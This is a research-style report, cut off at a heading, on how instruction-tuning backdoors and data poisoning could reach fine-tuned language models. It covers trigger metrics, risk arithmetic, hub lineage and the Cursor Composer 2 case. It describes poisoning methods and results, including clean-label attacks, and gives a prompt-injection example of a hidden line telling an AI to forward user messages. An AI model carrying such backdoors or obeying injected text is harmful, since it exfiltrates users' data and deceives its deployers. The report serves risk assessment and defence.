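# The practical risk of instruction-tuning backdoors in the supply chain of fine-tuned language models

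## Instruction tuning, backdoors and the path from dataset to product

An instruction-tuning backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a large language model learns from a small number of tampered training examples. The model shows this behaviour only when a chosen trigger appears in its input, and otherwise answers as its makers intended. Security researchers have installed such backdoors in many experiments. Whether one is likely to get from a tampered file into a product is a separate question, and the answer depends on how models are trained and on whose data.

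### How a model learns to follow instructions

During pretraining, a developer trains a language model on a very large collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents* that a base model treats even an instruction as text to complete. Given "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix a leaking tap", it may continue in the voice of a tenant on a forum: "I've asked him twice already and he never replies."

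Instruction tuning changes this by training the base model on requests that a developer has collected and paired with good responses. One pair might be the landlord request and a finished email that describes the leak and proposes a day for the repair. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, explains that only the response tokens count towards the error that training reduces. So the model learns to produce the response given whatever the request contains, and whoever writes the responses sets the model's behaviour. Instruction tuning is the most common form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the general name for further training in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs.

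SFT shows the model acceptable emails without showing which of two acceptable emails is better. To teach that, developers collect preferences. For example, an annotator reads a curt draft and a courteous one and picks the second. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict such choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correct results directly. Post-training is everything after pretraining: SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists the stages in their usual order: SFT, preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. A behaviour introduced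 during SFT must therefore survive further training to be present at release.

The amount of fine-tuning data varies widely. Barolo puts the human-written demonstrations behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, at roughly 13,000. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 recipe, which uses 2.1 million SFT examples and then 150,000 preference pairs. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for the SFT of the largest InstructGPT models, 60 for their preference training and 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3. SFT thus took about 1/740 of the pretraining compute, which helps explain why organisations that can't pretrain a large model can still fine-tune one. Methods such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, make fine-tuning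 easier still.

Several parties can affect the finished model. A fine-tuner is the person or organisation that trains an existing model further, and a deployer puts a model into use. A fine-tuner usually starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can run or train. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its checkpoint. Many such checkpoints are on model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models and datasets. Some of the training data comes from a teacher model, whose outputs are used to train another model, and some consists of agent traces, records of what a tool-using model observed and did. Fine-tuners need the provenance of a dataset or checkpoint, its documented origin and change history, to know whose work it contains.

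### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

Data poisoning means putting tampered examples into data that someone else will use to train a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) treats backdoor attacks as a subclass of data poisoning in which the malicious behaviour appears only under very specific conditions.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase precedes the question and the answer is the wrong city the user suggested. After training, the model corrects mistaken users unless the phrase is present, in which case it agrees with them. The phrase is the trigger, and security researchers call the behaviour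 it switches on the payload. A trigger need not be a phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed strings from "meta-triggers", such as a writing style or a type of sentence structure.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give the formal definition. Let $o$ be what the model observes: a conversation or, for an agent, also web pages and the results of tool calls. A policy $\pi$ turns each observation into probabilities over what the model does next. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the attack and $t$ for the trigger, then

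$$\pi_{\theta'}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{if } t \in o \\ \pi^{\star}_{\theta'}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the malicious policy and $\pi^{\star}$ the normal one. A single set of weights holds both.

Real models only approximate this clean switch, so researchers measure how far they fall short on each side. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour. In a slightly simplified form of the formula that Fendley and colleagues use,

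$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F\big(M(T(x_i))\big)$$

where $T$ adds the trigger to test input $x_i$, $M$ is the poisoned model, and $F$ equals 1 if the output shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 if it does not. Much hangs on $F$. For a classifier it is a simple comparison of labels, and *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) counts only test inputs whose correct label differs from the one the attacker wants, since the rest would inflate the score. For free text somebody has to judge whether a reply is, say, abusive or an unjustified refusal, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) gives that job to a strong language model. The same paper reports the ASR of models without a backdoor, which lies between 0 and 1.4%. That baseline matters: an ASR of 5% means little if a clean model already scores 4%.

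The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the attacker's behaviour appears anyway. Papers report it in different ways. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) studies triggers split into two halves that appear at different points in a conversation, and finds that one half alone sets off the backdoor in fewer than 10% of cases for one of its two models. Souly and colleagues report the complement, near-trigger accuracy, which is the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. They also report clean accuracy, which in their experiments measures the absence of the attacker's behaviour, whereas Khilar uses the term for correct answers to ordinary questions (about 0.88, with or without the backdoor).

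Suppose a tester who knows the trigger adds it to 200 requests and the model misbehaves on 180, an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. On 5,000 ordinary requests, the model misbehaves 5 times, a false-trigger rate of 0.1%. If this model then handles 100,000 requests a day, 10 of which contain the trigger, it will misbehave on about 9 of those 10 and on about 100 of the others. The people who get bad outputs by accident may complain, so an attacker has good reason to seek a very precise trigger, which also makes the backdoor harder to find with ordinary tests.

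The poison count is the number of tampered examples in a training set, and the poison rate is their share of it. If an attacker gets 210 examples into a set of 2.1 million, the rate is 0.01%, while the same 210 examples in a set of 13,000 give a rate of 1.6%. A later section examines whether the count or the rate determines an attack's success. Souly and colleagues found that it is mainly the count.

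### Prompt injection, malicious files and general bias

People often use "backdoor" for other problems that need other remedies.

Prompt injection is the attack most likely to be confused with a backdoor, because it also makes a model misbehave when certain text appears. A web page might contain a hidden line telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's messages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the weakness to the fact that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so the model can follow instructions in text it should treat only as data. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the model's training. The injected text has to state what the attacker wants, and the effect ends when the text is removed. A backdoor trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase with no instruction in it, because the response is already encoded in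 the model's weights. Scanning web pages for suspicious commands may therefore catch injected instructions but miss a backdoor trigger.

Boisvert and colleagues describe hidden instructions on a web page that hijack a teacher model while it is recording agent traces. If those traces are then used to train another model, the temporary injection can become a lasting part of that model's behavior.

Microsoft research released in February 2026 distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs them. An attacker can hide malware in a model file or its metadata so that it runs on the user's machine when the user loads the model. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against this, but they cannot detect a learned backdoor, which consists only of slightly different numbers in the weights. Reports of malicious uploads to model hubs often leave unclear whether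 they involve malware or a learned backdoor, and only the latter is evidence for the risk this report examines.

Bias that shows on every input can come from poisoning or, without any attacker, from the honest preferences of annotators. Fendley and colleagues describe a poisoning experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted responses biased an instruction-tuned model well beyond the subjects of the examples. In either case, a tester who asks ordinary political questions will see the slant. Bias becomes a backdoor when it depends on a condition. For example, a model that is fair about every company except one, which it always criticizes unfairly, fits the formal definition, with that company's name as the trigger. This kind of trigger is practical for the attacker because customers will type the name themselves.

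### Seven conditions for harm

For a poisoned example to hurt anyone, seven things have to happen, and the evidence for each is of a different quality.

An attacker must first get tampered examples into a source that somebody might train on, such as a public dataset or data delivered by a contractor. NIST notes that instruction tuning may deliberately draw on many human participants, and says that poisoning attacks on generative models "may be practical". For predictive systems such as spam filters, it calls these attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process. Souly and colleagues suggest that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web pages.

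Even if a fine-tuner chooses a poisoned dataset, the poisoned examples may not reach training, since many fine-tuners filter, deduplicate or sample what they download. An attacker can instead train a backdoored checkpoint and upload it, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. The attacker then controls the training but cannot be sure that anyone will choose the checkpoint.

Next, training must instil the behaviour, which is the condition that laboratory experiments measure best. The behaviour must also survive any later training, such as preference tuning by the same developer or a second round of fine-tuning by a customer. Researchers measure this persistence by the attack success rate (ASR) after the later training. Souly and colleagues consider the findings so far inconclusive on whether backdoors persist through post-training. In one of their experiments, continued training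 on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

For a backdoor to cause harm, the model must pass its tests and go into use. Tests that don't include the trigger are a weak obstacle, because a good backdoor doesn't change ordinary performance. Deployment is a stronger obstacle, because many fine-tuned models never reach customers.

After that, the trigger has to reach the deployed model. An attacker can type it into a public chatbot, but getting a rare phrase into an internal tool that only employees use is harder, unless the tool reads incoming email or web pages. Exposure also becomes more likely over time. If an agent has a 1% chance of encountering the trigger on any given day, independently of other days, it has a 97% chance of encountering it at least once in a year.

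Finally, the model's permissions must let the behaviour do damage. In experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, the agents could call tools that send data to an outside server, and the attack consisted of calling one at the wrong moment and passing it the user's information. A model that only writes text cannot send data itself, but it can still do harm through a person, such as a developer who runs the insecure code it suggests.

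### What the product of the conditions leaves out

The probability of harm is the product of seven probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

$$P(\text{harm}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The middle column describes an attacker who poisons one public dataset and hopes that one particular fine-tuner, picked at random, will use it. The right-hand column describes an attacker who has studied the victim first.

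| Condition, given all the earlier ones | Attacker without a target | Attacker with a chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered examples enter a source | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The fine-tuner selects them | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Training instils the behaviour | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The behaviour survives later training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model passes its tests and goes into use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The trigger reaches the model | 0.2 | 0.9 |
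| Permissions let the behaviour do damage | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | **0.0004** | **0.073** |

No figure in the middle column is below 10%, but their product is 1 in 2,500. This is the sound part of the argument that backdoors are a remote risk, and it also shows why a published ASR is a poor estimate of danger. Researchers who report an ASR of 90% have usually put the tampered examples in the training set and supplied the trigger themselves, which sets the probability of those conditions to 1. Souly and colleagues state that they do not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

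The word "given" in the table's heading matters because the conditions are not independent, and an attacker can't raise every number at once. More tampered examples generally make the behaviour stick better, but Fendley and colleagues note that a higher poison rate also degrades ordinary performance, and a worse model is less likely to pass its tests.

An attacker can raise some of these figures, though, by choosing the target well. The attacker on the right knows which dataset the company uses and has picked a company whose agent reads outside web pages and can send email. Only three figures change, but the product rises about 180-fold, to 7%, so an average over all fine-tuners is a poor guide to the risk for a company that someone has singled out.

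Repetition has a similar effect, because any one success is enough for the attacker. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.0004$ and 1,000 attempts, that is 33%.

Attempts that share a source are not independent, which affects how harm is distributed more than its average amount. If one fine-tuner's checkpoint goes to 1,000 deployers, the first five conditions hold or fail for all of them together. With the middle column's numbers, there is a 1% chance that these conditions hold. Each deployer then has a 4% chance of harm (0.2 × 0.2), so about 40 would be harmed together. In the other 99% of cases, nobody is harmed. The expected number of victims is 0.4, the same as with 1,000 separate attempts. Boisvert and colleagues warn that one compromised base model or data pipeline could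 spread a backdoor across thousands of deployments in this way. Because such an event would be rare, a long period without incidents would be weak evidence against the risk.

Permissions are the condition a deployer can control most directly. Cutting the last figure in the right-hand column from 0.9 to 0.05 lowers the product from 7% to 0.4%, even if nobody finds the backdoor. NIST similarly advises treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit what an attacker could do through their outputs. Blocking outbound network traffic is unlikely to be enough for an agent. Boisvert and colleagues observe that a backdoor could instead delete data, change access rights or send sensitive material through an approved email connector.

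## Who fine-tunes language models, and on whose data

How often tampered examples end up in training data depends on who does the fine-tuning and where they get their data. Four groups do most of the fine-tuning: frontier laboratories, makers of open models, companies that adapt open-weight models for their products, and individuals who upload modified models to hubs. Their exposure differs a lot. A hobbyist who trains a stranger's checkpoint on another stranger's dataset has to trust both of them, but few other people may ever use the result. A frontier laboratory can choose its suppliers, but a backdoor it missed could reach millions of users.

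### Frontier laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies pretrain and post-train their own models, and sell access to the best ones without releasing the weights. Most people who use a language model use one of theirs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue.

These laboratories publish little about where their current fine-tuning data comes from. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired contractors to write the demonstrations, and specialist data-labelling companies now sell this kind of work, sometimes across borders. In a November 2026 report, two committees of the US House of Representatives objected that American labelling companies supply training data to Chinese AI developers (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Every customer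 of such a company depends on how carefully the company hires and checks its writers.

Some closed models are also fine-tuned by the provider's customers. A customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a private copy of its model on it, and the customer uses the copy without seeing the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this "fine-tuning as a service" as one of four entry points for an attacker. That is weak evidence about which providers still sold the service in late 2026, since a survey of attacks also covers papers on older services. Where a provider does offer it, the customer's data matters as well as the provider's, and the customer may have taken the uploaded examples from anywhere.

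### Makers of open models

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others also pretrain and fine-tune models, but they let anyone download the checkpoints. Longpre and colleagues measured who supplies such models, using Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, and had annotators look up the origin and training methods of 2,875 popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. The table gives each group's share of downloads in that sample.

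| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| *Models with published training data* | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |

Companies' share of downloads has roughly halved and is now slightly smaller than that of unaffiliated users. The last row matters most for poisoning, because outsiders can't search private training data for tampered examples. By 2025, only about 40% of downloads were of models whose training data anyone could inspect. That figure may keep falling, because the developers gaining share mostly release only the weights. Two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had 14% of recent downloads.

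These figures cover all kinds of models, including image generators and speech recognisers. Text generators made up about 20% of downloads in 2025, and only 6.5% of downloads went to models with documented instruction tuning. The table is therefore a better guide to how open models in general spread than to how language models do.

Some of the data used to train open models comes from closed models. According to Yeni Şafak, the House committees allege that certain Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American systems for training. If so, those developers used a teacher model without its owner's consent and knew very little about its training data.

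### A fully open recipe: Tülu 3

A few developers publish everything, so anyone can count the sources of a model's training data. One is the Allen Institute for AI, the American non-profit behind Olmo 3. Its data card for Tülu 3, a family of post-trained models from November 2024, lists 939,344 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples from 19 datasets.

| Where the examples come from | Datasets | Examples | Share |
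|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written for Tülu 3, using invented personas for variety | 5 | 284,919 | 30% |
| Earlier maths, code and table datasets, mostly with model-written answers | 4 | 226,588 | 24% |
| Safety and refusal datasets from the institute and its collaborators | 3 | 110,983 | 12% |
| Volunteers (Aya and OpenAssistant) | 2 | 107,132 | 11% |
| Users' conversations with GPT-4 (WildChat) | 1 | 100,000 | 11% |
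| Academic task collections (FLAN and SciRIFF) | 2 | 99,982 | 11% |
| Paid annotators (No Robots) | 1 | 9,500 | 1% |
| Fixed answers about the model itself | 1 | 240 | under 0.1% |

The institute's researchers first listed the skills they wanted the model to have, such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. They looked for public datasets that taught those skills, generated new examples to fill gaps, removed material that overlapped with their test questions, and trained models on different mixtures to see which worked best. Selecting data by usefulness in this way would remove a dataset that made the model worse, but not one with a well-made backdoor.

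Volunteers and chat users contributed to about 22% of the examples. Aya and OpenAssistant volunteers could write responses, while WildChat users wrote only the requests, which GPT-4 answered. An attacker using WildChat would therefore first have had to get GPT-4 to give the desired reply. The researchers used only about half of the Aya dataset, so if they sampled at random, an attacker who had placed 200 tampered examples in it could expect about 100 to reach training.

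Most of the 19 datasets were made before Tülu 3 and for other purposes. Such reuse is normal, because good examples are expensive to produce and public datasets are free. But it means that an attacker who tampers with one example in a popular dataset can reach many victims, because the example can be copied into every new mixture that includes the dataset. The person who builds the mixture may be several steps away from anyone who read the example.

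### Companies that adapt open-weight models

A company can also take an open-weight model and train it further for one product. Reliable figures on how many companies do this are scarce. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 AI practitioners between April and July 2023. Of these, 48.1% said they fine-tuned third-party models, and 24.3% said they used none.

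The 48.1% is best read as the share among teams that already build AI systems, and as an upper bound for businesses as a whole. The researchers recruited people who work directly on models or data, and did not send the questionnaire to those who said they only used something like ChatGPT. Companies that only send prompts to a hosted model would therefore be missing from the sample, and there are probably many more of them. The answers also cover all sorts of AI, including image recognition, and predate most of today's open-weight models.

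Newer figures measure how much models are used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a statistic from the House committees' report about OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that this could understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter does not record what companies run on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its customers are a limited group and its numbers lean towards models that are hard to get elsewhere. Even with both problems corrected, the 60% would not measure how many companies fine-tune models, because a company can send prompts to an unmodified Qwen model on somebody else's server, as it would to GPT, without adding any training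 data of its own.

The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on a Chinese checkpoint. They chose these models for their performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, and Airbnb told the committees that proprietary models gave it only "limited flexibility".

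The main outside input for such a company is often the checkpoint, since one attraction of an open-weight model is that it can be trained on private data. DoorDash described its precautions to the committees: it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, and treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. The secure formats guard against malware, and a matching hash proves only that a file is the one its publisher released. Of these precautions, only distrusting the model's outputs and actions would help against a backdoor already in the published weights.

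### Cursor's Composer 2

Composer 2 is the best-documented case of a commercial product built on someone else's checkpoint. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August 2026, released the model in March 2026 for the AI agent in its code editor, Cursor. The model reads and edits a customer's files, runs shell commands and searches the web. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained it.

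Cursor first compared base models on how well they predicted the company's internal code, how much they knew about programming, how well they tracked a program's state, and how efficiently they would run. It chose Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

Cursor then continued Moonshot's pretraining on a large dataset, mainly code. It used sequences of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then extended them to 256,000 so that the model could handle long files and sessions. A short SFT phase on selected coding tasks followed, and then large-scale reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, and training adjusted its weights to favour the attempts that produced better code. Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised behaviour such as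 making a to-do list and not finishing it. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5.

SFT, the stage at which an instruction-tuning backdoor would enter, is thus a small part of the process. It is hard to tell from outside how exposed this stage was. Cursor's account of training describes the kinds of data used ("code-dominated", "targeted coding tasks") but does not name the datasets or the people who wrote the examples. The SFT examples may have come from Cursor's engineers, a contractor, a teacher model or a public dataset, and each source would give an attacker different opportunities. The Allen Institute lists 19 datasets for Tülu 3, so readers can ask about the sources of its data, but Cursor's customers have to trust that the company has done so itself.

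Reinforcement learning needs other kinds of outside input. Since the model learns from its own attempts, a tamperer would have to change the tasks, tests or environment, and could not simply supply a response to copy. Cursor ran each attempt in an isolated virtual machine and sent all internet traffic through a proxy that enforced rules on requests. Its partner, Fireworks AI, ran the copies of the model that produced the attempts and received updated weights after every training step. At least three companies therefore handled the model before a customer did, though the product carried only one company's name.

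Customers didn't know this at first, because Cursor's announcement left out Moonshot. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer found the connection within hours by inspecting the service's responses, which contained an internal model name referring to Kimi. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery. Either way, the origin of a widely used coding agent became known because someone outside Cursor investigated. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was authorised to use the model under a commercial arrangement through Fireworks, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". The technical report names the base model.

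Cursor's defence was that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, with the rest going into its own training. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that the next model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and trains on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share of the computing power at 85%. If Cursor measured both shares in the same way, its own training went from three times the computing power of the base to between five and six times. This increase strengthens Cursor's claim to credit for the model's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about safety, because the amount of later training is a poor measure of which inherited behaviours it removes.

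The two models also show how a series of products can be built on one checkpoint. If Kimi K2.5 had contained a backdoor (nothing suggests that it did), both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would have started with it. Cursor has since told the House committees that it will look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* gives the reason as "geopolitical risk", a concern based on who made the models, not on anything found in them. Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. That model would not start from another developer's checkpoint, but few fine-tuners have a parent company with one of the world's largest computing clusters.

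### Individuals and the family trees of models

Individuals are the largest group by number. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and used them to draw family trees that link each derivative to the model it came from. Derivatives include fine-tunes, adapters (small add-ons such as those LoRA produces) and quantised versions, which store the weights with less precision to fit on smaller machines.

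One of the smaller trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It had 18 direct descendants, 5 of them fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies. Two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own, and the tree grew to five generations and 147 models in total. Somebody who downloads a model from the bottom of this tree gets weights that several strangers may have changed since IBM released them.

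Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 pairs of a parent model and its fine-tuned child, or about one documented fine-tune for every ten models on the site. Their counts of larger family structures imply that in 40,922 of these pairs, about a fifth, the parent was itself a fine-tune, so the child is at least two training runs away from the original base. The real numbers are higher, because uploaders report these links themselves, and other fine-tuners besides Cursor have failed to name a base model.

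Documentation gets worse from parent model to child. About a third of the models on the site have no model card, the page where a developer is supposed to describe the model and how it was made. Models with known relatives nearly always have one, but a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording shows that software generated them. Licences also change. In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms seem to forbid this. Fine-tuners who don't pass on licence terms are unlikely to be more careful about recording where their data came from.

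Dataset records are even poorer. Uploaders most often name "imagefolder" as their dataset, but Hugging Face's software gives that label to any local folder of pictures, so it doesn't identify the data. Tracing a tampered dataset to the models trained on it would therefore be much harder than tracing a checkpoint to the models derived from it.

Most models on Hugging Face have hardly any users, so an attacker who uploads a backdoored, fine-tuned chatbot under a new name should expect few people to use it. Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than a million of the site's 1.88 million models but accounted for only 2.4% of downloads. Many popular uploads by individuals also aren't language models. FLUX.1-dev, which has the most derived models on Hugging Face, is an image generator.

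An attacker who took over an established intermediary's account would have an audience that a new uploader can't get, without needing to make a better model than anyone else. Three community accounts that convert well-known models into convenient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, received more than 22% of recent downloads. Their users want a model by DeepSeek or Meta and may hardly notice that a third party prepared the file.

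### Can an outsider write to the training set?

Li and colleagues find that most research on fine-tuning attacks assumes that the attacker can insert examples into the training data but can't change the weights. Whether real attackers can do this is disputed.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, make a typical version of the assumption. Their attacker is a third-party data provider who contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no control over the model, the training settings or the later use. The victim mixes this contribution with other data, then trains and deploys the model. In the main experiment the attacker supplies 364 examples, 1% of the total. The researchers defend the scenario by pointing out that organisations outsource data curation and use crowdsourced data. This shows that suppliers exist, but not how many of them could be malicious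 or how many buyers would accept their examples unread.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that training data was closed to outsiders for 71.6% of them and publicly accessible for 6.6%. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to send input to the finished system, and only 4.7% allowed both kinds of access. They compared the survey answers with a review of 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of these the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other 12 less than 10%. Few practitioners drew 10% to 30% of their data from public sources; most used either none or a great deal. The researchers conclude that academic work often overestimates what attackers can do, although every attack they studied was possible against someone in their sample.

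The sceptics are clearly right if "access" means that a stranger can open the final training file and edit it, but few attackers would need to do that. They could instead tamper with public data before it is collected. Among the practitioners who described their training data as closed, about 42% took at least some of it from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it from them. The same survey therefore supports two figures for exposure, below 7% for direct access and several times that for indirect access. The indirect figure is the relevant one for datasets assembled like Tülu 3's.

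The complaint about unrealistic fractions is also weaker now. It applies to papers that poison a tenth of a dataset or more, which were common when Grosse and colleagues wrote. If success depends mainly on the number of tampered examples, as Souly and colleagues found, the fraction can be tiny. The 364 examples that Liu and colleagues used would be 0.04% of the Tülu 3 mixture. It would take an experiment to show whether so few still work among so many clean ones, but an attacker could far more plausibly get 364 examples into a large public collection than control 10% of it.

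The survey has limits. It asked about outsiders, so the 6.6% does not count contractors or employees who write examples as part of their job. The respondents came from personal contacts, social media and professional chat groups, and a quarter of them skipped at least one of the questions about access. They also reported what they believed about their data, and a team that has never traced where its examples came from may call them closed in good faith.

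Other researchers avoid the dispute by assuming that the attacker has no access to the fine-tuner's data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker supplies the checkpoint, knows roughly what the developer wants to use it for, and then has no control over training. They give Composer 2 as an example of this kind of development. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned other people's models and so met this condition, about seven times as many as had publicly accessible training data.

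The two percentages are not directly comparable as risks, because anyone can try to add examples to a public dataset, while an attacker with a backdoored checkpoint has to get somebody to choose it over Qwen, Llama or Kimi. Cursor chose its model by testing how well each candidate handled code and how efficiently it ran. An unknown uploader would struggle to beat the other candidates on those tests, but a well-resourced laboratory, or someone who had broken into one, could do so with a backdoored model, because none of the tests would contain the trigger.

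## Data written by volunteers, paid annotators and users

An attacker who can't break into a developer's systems may still be able to contribute to its training data. Developers collect examples from volunteers, pay people to write responses and compare answers, and keep some of what users type into their products. A dishonest contributor's influence depends on how many examples they supply, whether they write the responses or only the requests, and who checks their work.

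### An attack on an open instruction collection

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) modelled an attacker who contributes to a public collection. It used Super-NaturalInstructions, a set of hundreds of language tasks whose academic organisers encouraged anyone to submit more. The attacker could add between 50 and 500 examples but had no access to the victim's model.

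The aim was to make a model treat any text as positive if it mentioned a chosen name. A comment filter with this backdoor would let through abusive comments that contained the name.

The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older Google language model, on roughly 500 examples from each of ten datasets, half of them about sentiment and half about toxic language. They put tampered examples into five of the ten datasets, so 100 tampered examples made up about 2% of the training set. They then tested the models on 13 tasks not used in training, such as judging food reviews and spotting hate speech. Every test input was negative and contained the name, and the attack success rate (ASR) was the share that the model labeled positive.

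With 100 negative texts mislabelled "positive", the ASR was 92.8%. More worryingly, the attack also worked with correctly labelled examples, where the attacker only chose which positive texts to submit, some of them barely positive. A hundred of these gave an ASR of 55.6%, 200 gave 71.6% and 400 gave 77.6%. With fewer than 100, the attack didn't work well. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

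Poisoned examples with correct labels pass the most obvious form of review, because a volunteer who checks whether each answer is right will find no errors. Replacing the answers will not remove the poison either, because the developer's own staff will write the same ones.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the name disrupt any task, including translation and summarising. This time they trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others, where the poisoned models often replied with a single character. The attack's effect depended heavily on how the tampered examples were distributed across tasks. When 756 tampered examples were placed in just two tasks, inserting the name lowered test scores by 10.6 points. A clean model lost 8.1 points on the same test, because swapping names in a text makes some of the reference answers wrong. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, scores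 fell by 43 to 46 points. So a volunteer who donates one or two tampered datasets would achieve very little with this attack, but someone who can slip a few examples into dozens of other people's tasks could seriously harm the model's performance. Maintainers could respond by limiting how many tasks one contributor may edit.

Larger models were easier to poison in only one of the paper's two attacks, though it is often cited for finding that they are easier to poison in general. On the sentiment tasks, the model with 3 billion parameters had more than double the ASR of the one with 770 million. When the attacker tried to disrupt every task, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0. The largest model is about a hundredth the size of Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, so we can infer little about current systems from either trend.

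Stopping training early weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy. The models normally made ten passes over the data, and they learned the backdoor more slowly than the ordinary tasks, with the largest changes after three to six passes. Stopping after two passes cut the ASR from 92.8% to 21.4%, but accuracy was 4.5% lower. Keeping all ten passes but using a much lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) brought the ASR down to 29.9% and reduced accuracy by 8.0%. A developer would have to accept this loss of accuracy on every model, whether or not anyone had attacked it, and couldn't measure how much the ASR had fallen without knowing the trigger.

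### Tampering with the instruction alone

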